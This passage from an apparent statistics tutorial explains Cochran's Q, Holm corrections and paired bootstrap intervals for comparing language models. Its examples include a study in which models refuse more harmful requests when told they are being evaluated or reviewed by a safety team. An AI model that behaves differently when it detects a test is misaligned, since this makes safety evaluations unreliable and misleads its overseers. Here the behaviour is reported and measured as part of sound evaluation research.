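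A permutation test replaces the chi-squared approximation. It repeatedly shuffles each prompt's outcomes among the models, which can change the column totals but not the row totals, and recalculates Q each time. The p-value is the share of shuffled datasets with a Q at least as large as the real one. The usual calculation counts the real dataset among them so that p is never zero. The test fixes the small-sample problem but not the exchangeability problem, since shuffling treats the models as interchangeable. In the example with two copies of one model, it would reject about as often as the chi-squared version.

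Cochran's Q also needs an outcome from every model on every prompt. The statistics package MedCalc drops any case with a missing value, so one model's technical failure on a prompt can remove that prompt from the comparison for every model.

### Finding out which models differ

A significant Q doesn't identify the models that differ. *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons* (2025), a paper on comparing search systems, makes the same point about its omnibus test: a rejection means that some system is different from the rest, but leaves the pairwise comparisons open. The usual next step is to run McNemar's test on each pair and correct the p-values. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of five language models on the same 100 orthodontic questions, follows this sequence with the Holm correction. For models A, B and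 C, the exact tests give:

| Pair | Only the first unsafe | Only the second unsafe | Exact p | Multiplied by | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 4 | 19 | 0.0026 | 3 | 0.008 |
| A and B | 5 | 13 | 0.096 | 2 | 0.19 |
| B and C | 8 | 15 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.21 |

Only A and C differ significantly. There is too little data to tell whether B differs from A, from C or from both, so it would be wrong to conclude that B is as safe as A and also as unsafe as C.

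The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, compares every p-value with 0.05 ÷ m, where m is the number of tests. *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) relaxes this cut-off for all but the smallest p-value. The smallest must still be at or below 0.05 ÷ m, but the next smallest is compared with 0.05 ÷ (m − 1), the one after that with 0.05 ÷ (m − 2), and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its cut-off, and that test and every remaining one count as non-significant.

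To see why this works, suppose that m₀ of the null hypotheses are true, and consider the first of these that Holm's procedure rejects. It has already rejected at most m − m₀ hypotheses, all of them false, so the cut-off at this step is at most 0.05 ÷ m₀. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the m₀ true hypotheses to have a p-value that small, which has a probability of at most m₀ × 0.05 ÷ m₀, or 5%. The tests don't have to be independent, as *Peruvian License Plate Recognition at the Edge* notes in its use of Q and Holm-corrected McNemar tests. This matters for pairwise comparisons, because A's results enter both the A–B test and the A–C test. Holm never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni, so there is no reason to prefer Bonferroni for tests like these.

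Papers usually report Holm-adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. For m comparisons, the Holm method multiplies the smallest raw p-value by m, the next smallest by m − 1 and so on. An adjusted value can't be lower than the one before it in this ranking, so ties are common. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, reports the same adjusted value, 0.065, for three pairs of models. It recommends treating adjusted values as a shifted significance threshold rather than as a precise measure for each comparison.

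#### Choosing the family

Holm's guarantee applies to a family, the set of tests that the researchers correct together, and the choice of family can change the result. In *evalci*, nine models produce 36 pairs. The paper highlights only the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking but corrects for all 36, because leaving out comparisons that were made but not reported is a common error. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) allows either family, neighbours only or all pairs, if the researchers declare their choice before they see any p-values. It also calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons roughly doubles the number of questions needed, and that Holm needs no more questions than Bonferroni.

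Splitting the tests into several families is a common compromise. *Benchmarking large language models*, a study of four model configurations on a radiation oncology question set, defined three families in advance: 6 overall comparisons, 24 by subject and 90 by subsection. The 90 subsection comparisons then don't make the correction for the overall ones stricter, but the 5% limit applies to each family separately, so the chance of a false positive somewhere in the study could be as high as 15%. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* reports two adjusted p-values for each planned test, one corrected for all 40 tests and one for only the 28 planned ones, so readers can see whether the choice of family mattered.

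Correction is cautious only when researchers hope to find a difference. A developer who wants to report that an update made no language less safe benefits from a large family of tests, since each real deterioration then needs stronger evidence. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) corrected 16 tests together, including negative controls, which were expected to show no effect. Seven tests were significant before the Holm correction and six after it. The one that lost significance was a negative control, but the paper warns that this doesn't establish that the control's effect was zero. A useful rule for such cases, from *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), is to state a test's conclusion only if the test had at least 80% power to find an effect of a chosen size at the Holm cut-off, and otherwise to report just the estimate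 and its interval.

#### Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed a procedure that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Holm's method instead limits the chance of even one false positive. The two rates are the same when every null hypothesis is true. Otherwise the false discovery rate is lower, so a procedure that controls only this rate can reject more null hypotheses.

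The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that is at most its rank × 0.05 ÷ m. That result and all those with smaller p-values are significant, even if some of them missed their own cut-offs. Benjamini and Hochberg proved the guarantee for independent tests, and later work extended it to some forms of positive dependence, whereas Holm's method is valid however the tests depend on each other.

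Benjamini-Hochberg suits screening, such as checking a model in 50 languages to decide which ones to examine further, where a few false leads do little harm. Holm is the better choice when each significant result will become a published claim about a named model. *Talent or Luck?* (2025), a study of bias in how language models explain people's successes and failures, bases its claims on Benjamini-Hochberg and also reports the stricter Holm correction, under which fewer of its findings are significant.

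#### Is an omnibus test necessary first?

Many researchers run pairwise tests only after a significant omnibus test such as Cochran's Q, and MedCalc does the same. Holm's correction controls the family-wise error rate without that first test. Researchers who planned a few contrasts in advance can test them directly, and also requiring a significant Q can make them miss a real difference.

Suppose a developer planned to compare models A and C, which disagree on 20 prompts, split 5–15. The exact p-value is 0.041. A third model, B, falls between them, with splits of 7–13 against A and 8–12 against C. As with the chi-squared test, including the intermediate model weakens the omnibus result, giving a Q of 5.07 and a p-value of 0.079. A developer who required a significant Q before comparing pairs would not run the planned test of A against C.

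With exactly three models, a significant Q lets researchers test each pair at 0.05 with no further correction, provided that Q's own false-positive rate is at most 5%. If the three rates aren't all equal, at most one pair can be equal, so at most one true null hypothesis can be rejected by mistake. With four models, the pairwise tests still need correction. If model D is far less safe than A, B and C, Q will almost always be significant, even when A, B and C are equally safe. Three uncorrected tests among those three would then give at least one false positive about 12% of the time.

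Cochran's Q is most useful when the question is whether any of the models or conditions differ, for instance whether a model's refusals depend at all on how a system prompt describes its setting.

### Five evaluation cues in six languages

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, asked a question of this kind. Language models can often tell when somebody is testing them, and may refuse more harmful requests as a result, which would make safety tests too optimistic. The researchers put one of five short cues before each request. All five start with the sentence "You are a helpful AI assistant", and four add a note:

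| Cue | Added note | Change in refusal, harmful | Change in refusal, benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | – | – |
| Logging | responses are logged for service quality | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Safety review | responses are logged and reviewed by the AI safety team | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| Metadata tag | a machine-style tag that marks a safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Explicit test | this is a formal AI safety evaluation with scored responses | +13.8 | +3.9 |

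The changes are in percentage points relative to the plain cue, averaged over four models (Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Sarvam-M) and six languages (English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada). Each model answered 199 harmful and 200 benign prompts in every language under every cue, for a total of 47,880 responses. A language-model judge labelled each response without seeing the cue, the model or the language.

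Garg and colleagues ran Cochran's Q separately for each combination of model and language, with the five cues as conditions. They applied the Holm correction to the 24 tests on harmful prompts and, separately, to the 24 on benign prompts. After correction, 23 of the tests on harmful prompts and 7 of those on benign prompts were significant.

The largest Q, 85.85, came from Qwen3-32B in Tamil, where refusals of harmful prompts rose from 129 under the plain cue to 176 under the explicit one. Readers can partly check this value without the raw data. The paper reports that 64 prompts changed label across the five cues. With five conditions, each of these prompts adds 4 or 6 to the denominator of Q. Q must therefore be between 72 and 109, given the refusal rates and this count.

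The 23 significant results on harmful prompts support the claim that refusal depends on the cue in each of those combinations, but they don't show which cue matters or in which direction. The planned comparison of the explicit cue with the plain one provides that evidence, as refusal of harmful prompts rose in all 24 combinations and significantly in 23.

Gemma-3-27B in Telugu was the exception in both analyses. It refused 91.5% of harmful prompts under the plain cue, so its refusal rate had little room to rise. Twenty-two prompts changed label, but the changes largely cancelled out. Refusal rates under the other cues ranged from 93.0% to 94.5%. This is weak evidence that the cues have no effect on Gemma in Telugu.

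The 17 non-significant results on benign prompts also need careful interpretation. In English, no model refused more than 4% of benign prompts under any cue, and only 3 to 12 of the 200 prompts changed label, so Q had very little data from which to detect a difference. All seven significant results were in the Indic languages, where benign refusals were more common.

In some of these seven, the omnibus test detected variation that the planned contrast missed. Gemma-3-27B refused 12.5% of benign Telugu prompts under the plain cue and 16.5% under the explicit one, a difference that was not significant. It refused 20.5% under the metadata tag, and Q across all five cues was significant (adjusted p = 0.046). This result also needs the most caution. Some of the cues are more alike than others, so the outcomes may not be exchangeable even if the rates are equal, and this could push a borderline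 p-value below 0.05.

Garg and colleagues repeated all 48 tests with 10,000 random shuffles and reached the same decision each time. This is good evidence that the chi-squared approximation was adequate, but it does not test exchangeability.

#### Four significant results or one average

Their secondary contrast compares the safety-review cue with the logging cue. Both state that somebody is logging the responses, and neither contains the words "test" or "evaluation". The difference therefore isolates the effect of mentioning a safety team. On harmful prompts, 11 of the 24 McNemar tests were significant before the Holm correction and 4 after it. Recomputing the exact p-values from the published discordant counts shows where the others dropped out:

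| Rank | Model and language | Refused only with logging cue | Refused only with safety-review cue | Exact p | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-32B, Telugu | 4 | 25 | 0.0001 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |
| 2 | Qwen2.5-72B, Kannada | 6 | 26 | 0.0005 | 0.0022 | 0.0042 |
| 3 | Qwen2.5-72B, Telugu | 3 | 18 | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.0063 |
| 4 | Sarvam-M, Tamil | 3 | 18 | 0.0015 | 0.0024 | 0.0083 |
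| 5 | Qwen3-32B, Bengali | 4 | 18 | 0.0043 | 0.0025 | 0.0104 |
| 6 | Qwen3-32B, Tamil | 4 | 18 | 0.0043 | 0.0026 | 0.0125 |
| 7 | Qwen3-32B, English | 1 | 11 | 0.0063 | 0.0028 | 0.0146 |
| 8 | Sarvam-M, Bengali | 4 | 17 | 0.0072 | 0.0029 | 0.0167 |
| 9 | Qwen2.5-72B, Bengali | 3 | 13 | 0.0213 | 0.0031 | 0.0188 |

Holm stops at the fifth row, while Benjamini-Hochberg would count the first eight results as significant. Holm would also count those eight if each model's six languages were treated as a separate family, but the chance of at least one false positive across all the models could then be as high as 20%. The twelfth-ranked result, Qwen2.5-72B in Tamil, has the same 10–22 split as the earlier example, and its exact p-value of 0.0501 kept it out of the original 11.

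Refusal was higher with the safety-review cue in all 24 combinations, so the direction of the effect was far more consistent than "4 out of 24" suggests. The average increase was 4.6 percentage points, with a 95% bootstrap interval of 3.6 to 5.7. The discordant counts total 313 responses that switched to refusal and 93 that switched away from it.

The four significant tests support claims about specific combinations, such as that the cue of mentioning a safety team makes Qwen3-32B refuse more harmful requests in Telugu. The average supports the broader claim that the cue raises refusal on average across these models and languages. Most of the separate tests lacked the power to detect an effect of about 5 points with 199 prompts and a strict cut-off, so the 20 non-significant results don't show that the cue failed in those combinations.

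The average doesn't show that the cue works everywhere, either. The mean rise was only 2.1 points for Gemma-3-27B, against 6.4 for Qwen3-32B, and none of Gemma's six tests was significant even before correction. The 24 matching signs also aren't 24 independent pieces of evidence. The six languages share the same 199 requests in translation, so one request that is sensitive to the cue could move several results at once. The chance of all 24 signs matching would be about 1 in 8 million only if they were independent and each direction were equally likely.

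### Fourteen models and impossible problems

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, used Q to compare models rather than prompts. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and a version made impossible by changing one value or assumption, for example by setting a load above the beam's collapse load. The models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve". On an impossible problem, the correct outcome was a rejection, meaning "cannot solve" or a withheld answer.

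Haiku 4.5 rejected the fewest of the 30 impossible problems, 2, while Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30. Cochran's Q was 220 with 13 degrees of freedom, and the reported p-value is about 10⁻³⁹. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, the models solved anywhere from none to all 25, and Q was 173. The chi-squared approximation is not reliable that far into the tail, so p-values like this one are best read as "extremely small".

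Q grows with the number of problems, so the two values are hard to compare directly. Its maximum is n(k − 1), which is 390 for the 30 impossible problems and 325 for the 25 valid ones. The Q values of 220 and 173 are 0.56 and 0.53 of those maximums, so the models differed about as much in one task as in the other.

Q adds little to the raw scores when the spread is this wide. Two models solved none of the 25 valid problems, which alone would make Q large. Yang and Wang caution that 25 problems are too few to separate the seven models that solved 22 to 25 of them, so the tiny p-value doesn't support the order of the models in the top half of the ranking.

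For more specific claims, they planned six pairwise contrasts using exact McNemar tests with the Holm correction. They had scored nine of the problem pairs before writing this plan, so the tests used only the 21 pairs added later. Sonnet 5.5 rejected 18 impossible problems that Sonnet 5 did not, and the reverse never happened. Opus 5 rejected 15 that Opus 4.8 did not, and Opus 4.8 rejected one that Opus 5 did not. The Holm correction multiplies the raw p-values of 0.000008 and 0.0005 by 6 and 5, which gives adjusted values of 0.00005 and 0.0026.

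About a day later, Yang and Wang began a second round of testing with the same prompts. Opus 5 rejected 12 of the 30 impossible problems, down from 23, 26 and 29 in three earlier runs. Opus 4.8 rejected 9. On the 21 added pairs, the split was 2–0, with an adjusted p-value of 1. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether its results vary more between runs than the first three suggested.

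The Holm correction doesn't address this kind of failure because it adjusts only for the number of tests. McNemar's test accounts for random variation between problems, but it cannot distinguish a change that affects a whole run from a lasting difference between models. The Sonnet gap did hold up, with a 9–0 split and an adjusted p-value of 0.016, although a usage limit left only 10 of the 21 pairs to compare. In three of those 10 pairs, Sonnet 5's call ended without a reply, which counted as a failure to reject. The seven pairs with replies from both models split 6–0, with an adjusted p-value of 0.125.

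## What does a bootstrapped effect size add to a p-value?

A p-value depends on the number of prompts as well as the size of the difference, so researchers need to report the size separately. An effect size measures the difference, and an interval around it shows how precise the estimate is. Newcombe's and Tango's formulas give an interval for a simple difference between two rates. The bootstrap, which recomputes a statistic on many resampled versions of the data, can give one for almost any effect size, including those with no convenient formula.

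### Five measures of one difference

Models A and B gave 12 and 24 unsafe responses to the same 100 prompts. In one version of the paired table, 2 prompts drew an unsafe response only from A and 14 only from B. In the other version, the counts were 10 and 22. Researchers can express the difference in at least five ways:

| Measure | Formula | 2–14 table | 10–22 table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | p̂B − p̂A | 12 points | 12 points |
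| Risk ratio | p̂B ÷ p̂A | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Odds ratio | [p̂B ÷ (1 − p̂B)] ÷ [p̂A ÷ (1 − p̂A)] | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Matched odds ratio | c ÷ b | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Cohen's h | 2 arcsin √p̂B − 2 arcsin √p̂A | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The difference is the number of extra unsafe responses per 100 prompts. The risk ratio depends on which outcome the researchers count, because B gives twice as many unsafe responses as A but 0.86 times as many safe ones. The odds ratio avoids this problem, since swapping the two outcomes turns 2.3 into 1 ÷ 2.3.

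The matched odds ratio is the only one of the five that depends on the pairing. If B multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by the same factor on every prompt, c ÷ b estimates that factor. The ordinary odds ratio compares averages over all prompts and is usually closer to 1 when some prompts are much harder than others.

The choice of measure can change how large an effect seems. When Garg and colleagues told Qwen2.5-72B in Kannada that it was taking a formal safety test, its refusals of harmful prompts rose from 131 to 176 out of 199. Forty-eight prompts switched to refusal and 3 switched from it. This change can be reported as a rise of 22.6 percentage points, a risk ratio of 1.3, an odds ratio of 4.0 or a matched odds ratio of 16. It can also be reported as a two-thirds fall in the number of responses that were not refusals, from 68 to 23.

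Jacob Cohen's h puts both rates on a scale where their sampling error is nearly constant. The standard error of an ordinary rate is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%, whereas 2 arcsin √p̂ has a variance of about 1 ÷ n whatever the true rate. A given h is therefore about equally easy to detect anywhere on the scale, which makes it convenient for planning sample sizes. But it ranks changes differently from the other measures:

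| Change in unsafe rate | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 3% | 3 points | infinite | infinite | 0.35 |
| 1% to 3% | 2 points | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.15 |
| 12% to 24% | 12 points | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.32 |
| 44% to 56% | 12 points | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.24 |

A rise from 0% to 3% gives a larger h than a rise from 12% to 24%, although it adds a quarter as many unsafe responses. This is because h stretches the scale near zero to even out the sampling error, not because the first unsafe responses matter most, though a developer might reasonably think they do.

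The constant-variance approximation also fails when counts are this small. With 100 separate prompts per model, multiplying h by √(100 ÷ 2) gives an approximate z-statistic. For 0 unsafe responses against 3, this is 2.46 (p = 0.014), but Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.25. For most safety results, it is clearest to report the two rates and their difference in percentage points. Adding a ratio is useful when both rates are low.

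### A large h and a large test statistic

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* reports an h of 1.30 for Qwen3Guard-8B, a model that screens prompts for harmful requests. Its accuracy fell from 91.0% on 1,300 prompts from public datasets to 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study. (The formula gives 1.29 for these rounded rates.) The paper calls any h of 0.5 or more large, while Cohen's benchmarks were 0.2 for small, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large. The fall is large on either scale, but the 0.32 for models A and B is medium on the paper's scale and closer to small on Cohen's.

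An h of 1.30 is harder to interpret than a fall of 57.2 percentage points, and neither shows why accuracy fell. The two rates come from different prompts, so the new prompts may have been harder as well as unfamiliar. The mix of prompts also affects accuracy, which counts both harmful prompts blocked and harmless prompts allowed. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 are harmful, compared with 800 of the 1,300 public ones. A guardrail that blocked 10% of harmful prompts and allowed 98% of harmless ones in both sets would have an accuracy of 44% on the public prompts and 16% on the new ones. This difference gives an h of 0.62, even though the guardrail handles each type of prompt equally well in both sets.

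The different composition of the two sets explains at most about 5 points of Qwen3Guard's 57-point fall. To score 91.0% on the public set, the model must have blocked at least 85% of the harmful prompts there. If it had blocked the same share of the new harmful prompts, its accuracy on the new set would have been at least 86%. An ordinary interval for the fall, treating the two sets as independent samples, runs from about 49 to 65 points.

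A test statistic is a worse measure of size than h. Yu, Choi and Kim (2025), in *Delving into Multilingual Ethical Bias*, asked language models for unacceptable answers to sensitive questions in six languages. They used McNemar's test to compare how often a model declined in each pair of languages. In their heatmaps, they read a larger McNemar statistic as greater bias, and they compare the values between models. But the statistic also depends on the number of questions:

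χ² = n × (difference in rates)² ÷ (share of discordant prompts)

With ten times as many prompts in the same proportions as the 2–14 table, the statistic would rise from 9 to 90, but the difference would still be 12 points. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled values are higher because they have more data.

Even when every model gets the same number of questions, a larger McNemar statistic doesn't always mean a larger difference. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, one model declines 12 only in Hindi and none only in German, while another declines 55 only in Hindi and 30 only in German. The second model has the larger difference (25 points versus 12) but the smaller statistic (7.4 versus 12.0), because its many disagreements in both directions make the difference less certain.

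The test was designed to detect a difference, and it found one in 127 of the 135 comparisons across nine topics. The rates at which the model declined are a better guide to the size of the bias. Yu and colleagues also report these rates, which were highest in Hindi, Chinese and Korean and low in Spanish and German.

### Resampling whole prompts

To measure the uncertainty in an effect size, researchers would ideally draw many fresh samples of prompts and see how much the effect varied. Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979 as a substitute, in which the existing sample stands in for the population. For a paired comparison, the percentile version works as follows:

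1. Make a table with one row per prompt, containing the outcomes of all the models or conditions.
2. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement. Some prompts will appear twice or more. With 100 prompts, about 37 will be missing from a typical resample.
3. Recompute the effect size from the resampled rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, commonly 10,000.
5. Sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

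For the 10–22 table, one resample might contain 13 rows where only A is unsafe and 19 where only B is, a gap of 6 points instead of 12. Over many resamples, the middle 95% of the gaps run from 1 to 23 points. Newcombe's paired interval, which needs no resampling, is 1.0 to 22.8 points.

In Garg and colleagues' comparison of the safety-review and logging cues, Qwen2.5-72B in Tamil had the same 10–22 split and a bootstrap interval of 0.5 to 11.6 points. That interval again corresponds to 1 to 23 extra refusals, but out of 199 prompts rather than 100.

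Step 2 has to draw whole rows. If researchers resample A's outcomes and B's outcomes separately, they break the link between the models' results on each prompt, and the interval becomes one for independent samples. The effect on the standard error depends on the prompts where both models had the same outcome:

| Data | Prompts | Standard error, whole rows | Standard error, separate resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
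| 2–14 table | 100 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| 10–22 table | 100 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 10–22 split, Qwen2.5-72B in Tamil | 199 | 2.8 | 4.9 |

In the 10–22 table, separate resampling makes the interval slightly too narrow because A's and B's failures are negatively correlated. For Qwen2.5-72B in Tamil, it would make the interval too wide. The model refused 106 prompts under both cues and 61 under neither, so its outcomes under the two cues were strongly positively correlated. The paired interval is 0.5 to 11.6 points, which excludes zero, but separate resampling would widen it to about −3.5 to 15.6, which includes zero.

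More resamples make the percentiles more stable, but they don't add data. For a plain paired gap, the counts b and c and the number of prompts determine the bootstrap distribution.

### The BCa adjustment

The percentile interval can be inaccurate when the resampled effects are skewed or when their median differs from the observed effect. Efron's bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval, published in 1987, uses the same resamples but needs two extra numbers to choose different percentiles.

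The bias correction, z₀, comes from the share of resampled effects that are below the observed one, counting ties as half. The analyst converts this share to a position on the standard normal curve, so a share of exactly 50% gives a z₀ of 0. The acceleration, a, allows for a standard error that changes with the size of the effect. To estimate it, the analyst leaves out one prompt at a time and recalculates the effect:

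a = Σdᵢ³ ÷ [ 6 × (Σdᵢ²)^(3/2) ]

Here dᵢ is the average of all the leave-one-out effects minus the effect without prompt i. The new lower percentile is

Φ( z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) ÷ [1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)] )

where Φ converts a position on the normal curve back to a share. The upper percentile uses +1.96 in place of −1.96. If z₀ and a are both zero, the formulas return the usual 2.5% and 97.5%.

For the gap in the 2–14 table, z₀ and a are both about 0.02, so BCa takes the 3.2nd and 98.1st percentiles. The gap can change only in whole points, and the interval is 5 to 20 points with or without the adjustment. How the program treats ties matters more. If it counted only resampled gaps below 12, BCa would give 4 to 19 points, because many resamples have a gap of exactly 12.

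The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap interval is more useful for effects with a long-tailed distribution, such as ratios, if the sample is large enough. It can't be computed when every resample gives the same effect, because the formula for the acceleration term, a, becomes 0 ÷ 0.

### Averages, ratios and differences between differences

The bootstrap is most useful for quantities that combine many results from the same prompts. In Garg and colleagues' study, for example, the safety-review cue had an average effect of 4.6 points, with a bootstrap interval of 3.6 to 5.7. Treating the 24 combinations of model and language as independent samples would give an interval of about 3.8 to 5.4, which is too narrow because the combinations share the same 199 requests. Resampling each request together with all its outcomes accounts for this without a special formula, and researchers can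 resample larger groups of related prompts in the same way.

A bootstrap can also put an interval around a ratio of effects. The average effect of the formal safety-test notice was 3.5 times as large on harmful prompts as on harmless ones (13.8 points against 3.9). To get an interval for this ratio, researchers would resample the harmful and harmless prompts separately, because they are different sets, and recompute the ratio each time. Each resampled prompt would keep all its outcomes.

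The bootstrap can also estimate how much two effects differ. Gemma-3-27B refused 11 harmless Hindi prompts only when it was told about the test, and none only when it wasn't. In Bengali the split was 9–0. After the Holm correction, the change was significant in Hindi (p = 0.021) but not in Bengali (p = 0.082). This doesn't establish that telling the model matters in only one language, because the effects, 5.5 and 4.5 points, are just one point apart. If the changes in the two languages were unrelated, the interval for that difference would run from about −3.3 to 5.3 points. A bootstrap that resamples the 200 shared prompts would account for any that changed in both languages.

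Garg and colleagues found that the test notice raised refusal of harmful prompts by 14.4 points in the Indic languages and 10.6 in English. The paper doesn't give a confidence interval for the 3.8-point gap between these averages. One can't be derived from the separate significance tests for each language, so it would have to be calculated before claiming that the effect is larger in Indic languages.

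### Changes in only one direction

A bootstrap resamples only the outcomes in the sample, so its interval has zero width when a model gives no unsafe responses. Bootstrap intervals are least reliable near such extremes, although *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* describes its own as robust "even for accuracy values near 0 or 1". The paper's main results are far from these extremes, and its interval for Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy, 83.4% to 87.1%, agrees with the textbook formula to within about 0.1 percentage points.

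This problem is less obvious in paired data. If every discordant pair goes the same way, no resample can contain a pair that goes the other way. With the test notice, Gemma-3-27B refused one harmless English prompt that it did not refuse without the notice, and no prompt changed in the other direction. The bootstrap interval for the change is 0.0 to 1.5 points, which seems to rule out a reduction in refusals. Newcombe's paired interval for the same 200 prompts is −1.6 to 2.9 points.

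With a few more changes in one direction, the bootstrap interval excludes zero. If 4 of 100 prompts become unsafe after an update and none become safe, only 1.7% of resamples would omit all four, so the interval runs from 1 to 8 percentage points. The exact McNemar test gives p = 0.125. The asymptotic version gives p = 0.046, which agrees with the bootstrap, but four prompts are weak evidence for a claim either way.

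Garg and colleagues' results for harmless prompts show how often intervals and adjusted tests can disagree. When they compared the test notice with the plain cue, 11 of the 24 bootstrap intervals excluded zero, but only 3 of the McNemar tests were significant after the Holm correction. Recalculating the exact p-values shows two causes for the other eight:

| Cause | Results | Example | Bootstrap interval | Exact p | Holm-adjusted p |
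|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction for 24 tests | 7 | Gemma-3-27B in Bengali, 9–0 | 2.0 to 7.5 | 0.004 | 0.082 |
| Small counts | 1 | Qwen2.5-72B in Hindi, 9–2 | 0.5 to 7.0 | 0.065 | 0.916 |

Seven of the eight had exact p-values below 0.05 before the correction. The intervals aren't adjusted for multiple comparisons, so each one describes a single result, while the Holm-adjusted p-value accounts for all 24. In the Bengali example, Holm multiplied the raw p-value by 21. An interval and an adjusted p-value can therefore disagree without either being wrong. A paper should state which intervals it has adjusted.

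The Hindi interval and p-value would conflict even if Hindi were the only test. The bootstrap uses the observed split to estimate how much b and c vary, whereas the exact test calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven. The exact test is also conservative with so few pairs. The mid-p version gives p = 0.039, which is consistent with the interval.

Small counts affect the Bengali result too, although the effect isn't visible at the 95% level. A Bonferroni adjustment for 24 intervals would raise the confidence level of each to 99.8%, leaving about 0.1% in each tail. Only about 1 in 10,000 resamples would omit all nine changed prompts, so the wider interval would still exclude zero. But if changes in either direction were equally likely, all nine would go in the observed direction about 1 time in 500, which is too often to pass the same threshold. Adjusting for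 the number of comparisons therefore wouldn't remove the disagreement between the two methods, because the bootstrap understates the tail probability when no prompt changes the other way.

The bootstrap breaks down sooner for ratios than for differences. The matched odds ratio for the 2–14 table is 7, but it depends on only two prompts where A alone was unsafe. About 13% of resamples would contain neither prompt, making c ÷ b infinite, so the bootstrap interval has no finite upper limit. An exact alternative starts with a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of discordant pairs on which only B is unsafe. For 14 out of 16, this interval runs from 61.7% to 98.5%. Converting each limit p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), gives an interval of 1.6 to 64 for the matched odds ratio. The data are good evidence that B is worse, but they give only a very imprecise estimate of how many times worse.

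### Refusals in English and Somali

Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, combined three of these methods. Four openly available models each answered 100 harmful prompts in English and the same prompts in Somali, with one response per prompt. Dahir resampled the prompt pairs 10,000 times to put intervals around the differences in refusal rate, and applied the exact McNemar test to the discordant pairs:

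| Model | English refusals | Somali refusals | Gap in points | Refused only in English | Refused only in Somali | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% | 93 (88 to 98) | 93 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% | 78 (68 to 87) | 82 | 4 | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% | 71 (61 to 80) | 73 | 2 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% | 40 (31 to 50) | 40 | 0 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

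The p-values are strong evidence that all four models refused less often in Somali, but they don't show that Llama almost stopped refusing while Gemma still refused most of the prompts.

Dahir replaced the zero-width bootstrap intervals for the two English rates of 100% with Wilson intervals of 96% to 100%. But the intervals for the gaps still come from the bootstrap, in which English refusal is 100% in every resample, so they reflect only the uncertainty about the Somali rate. Newcombe's paired method includes the uncertainty about both rates and gives 85 to 97 points for Llama instead of 88 to 98. For Gemma it gives 30 to 50, almost the same as the bootstrap, because most of the uncertainty comes from the Somali rate. With gaps this large, the choice of method makes no practical difference. It could matter for a model that refused 100% of prompts in English and 97% in Somali.

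The choice of outcome matters far more than the choice of interval in this study. A response that isn't a refusal isn't necessarily harmful, and many of the Somali responses were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language:

| Model | Complied in English | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya-23-8B | 17 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 4 | 71 |
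| Gemma-2-9B | 0 | 10 | 30 |

Qwen's refusal rate was 71 points lower in Somali than in English, but it complied with 4 requests in each language. Aya complied with 13 fewer requests in Somali than in English. Dahir therefore describes the result as a gap in explicit refusal and warns against reading it as a rate of harmful help. In a further test with 50 harmless Somali prompts, none of Qwen's answers and only 6% of Llama's were on topic, so much of the gap may reflect poor Somali rather than a specific failure of safety training.

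Dahir also calculated refusal as a share of the responses that were clear enough to classify. In Somali, this was 86.2% for Qwen (25 of 29) and 85.7% for Gemma (60 of 70), although their overall refusal rates were 25% and 60%. The denominator is uncertain because the number of clear responses would vary between samples of prompts. A bootstrap can allow for this by recounting both the refusals and the clear responses in each resample. The paper gives no interval for these shares. A Wilson interval for 25 of 29, treating 29 as fixed, runs from 69% to 95%, so the true shares for Qwen and Gemma could differ substantially.

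### Is the bootstrap necessary?

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary "unless a complicated sampling scheme or estimator is being used". With many questions, the central limit theorem justifies a normal approximation, and a formula gives the standard error of a paired difference. The examples support this for ordinary gaps. For the 10–22 table, the bootstrap interval is 1 to 23 points and the paired Wald interval is 1.2 to 22.8 points.

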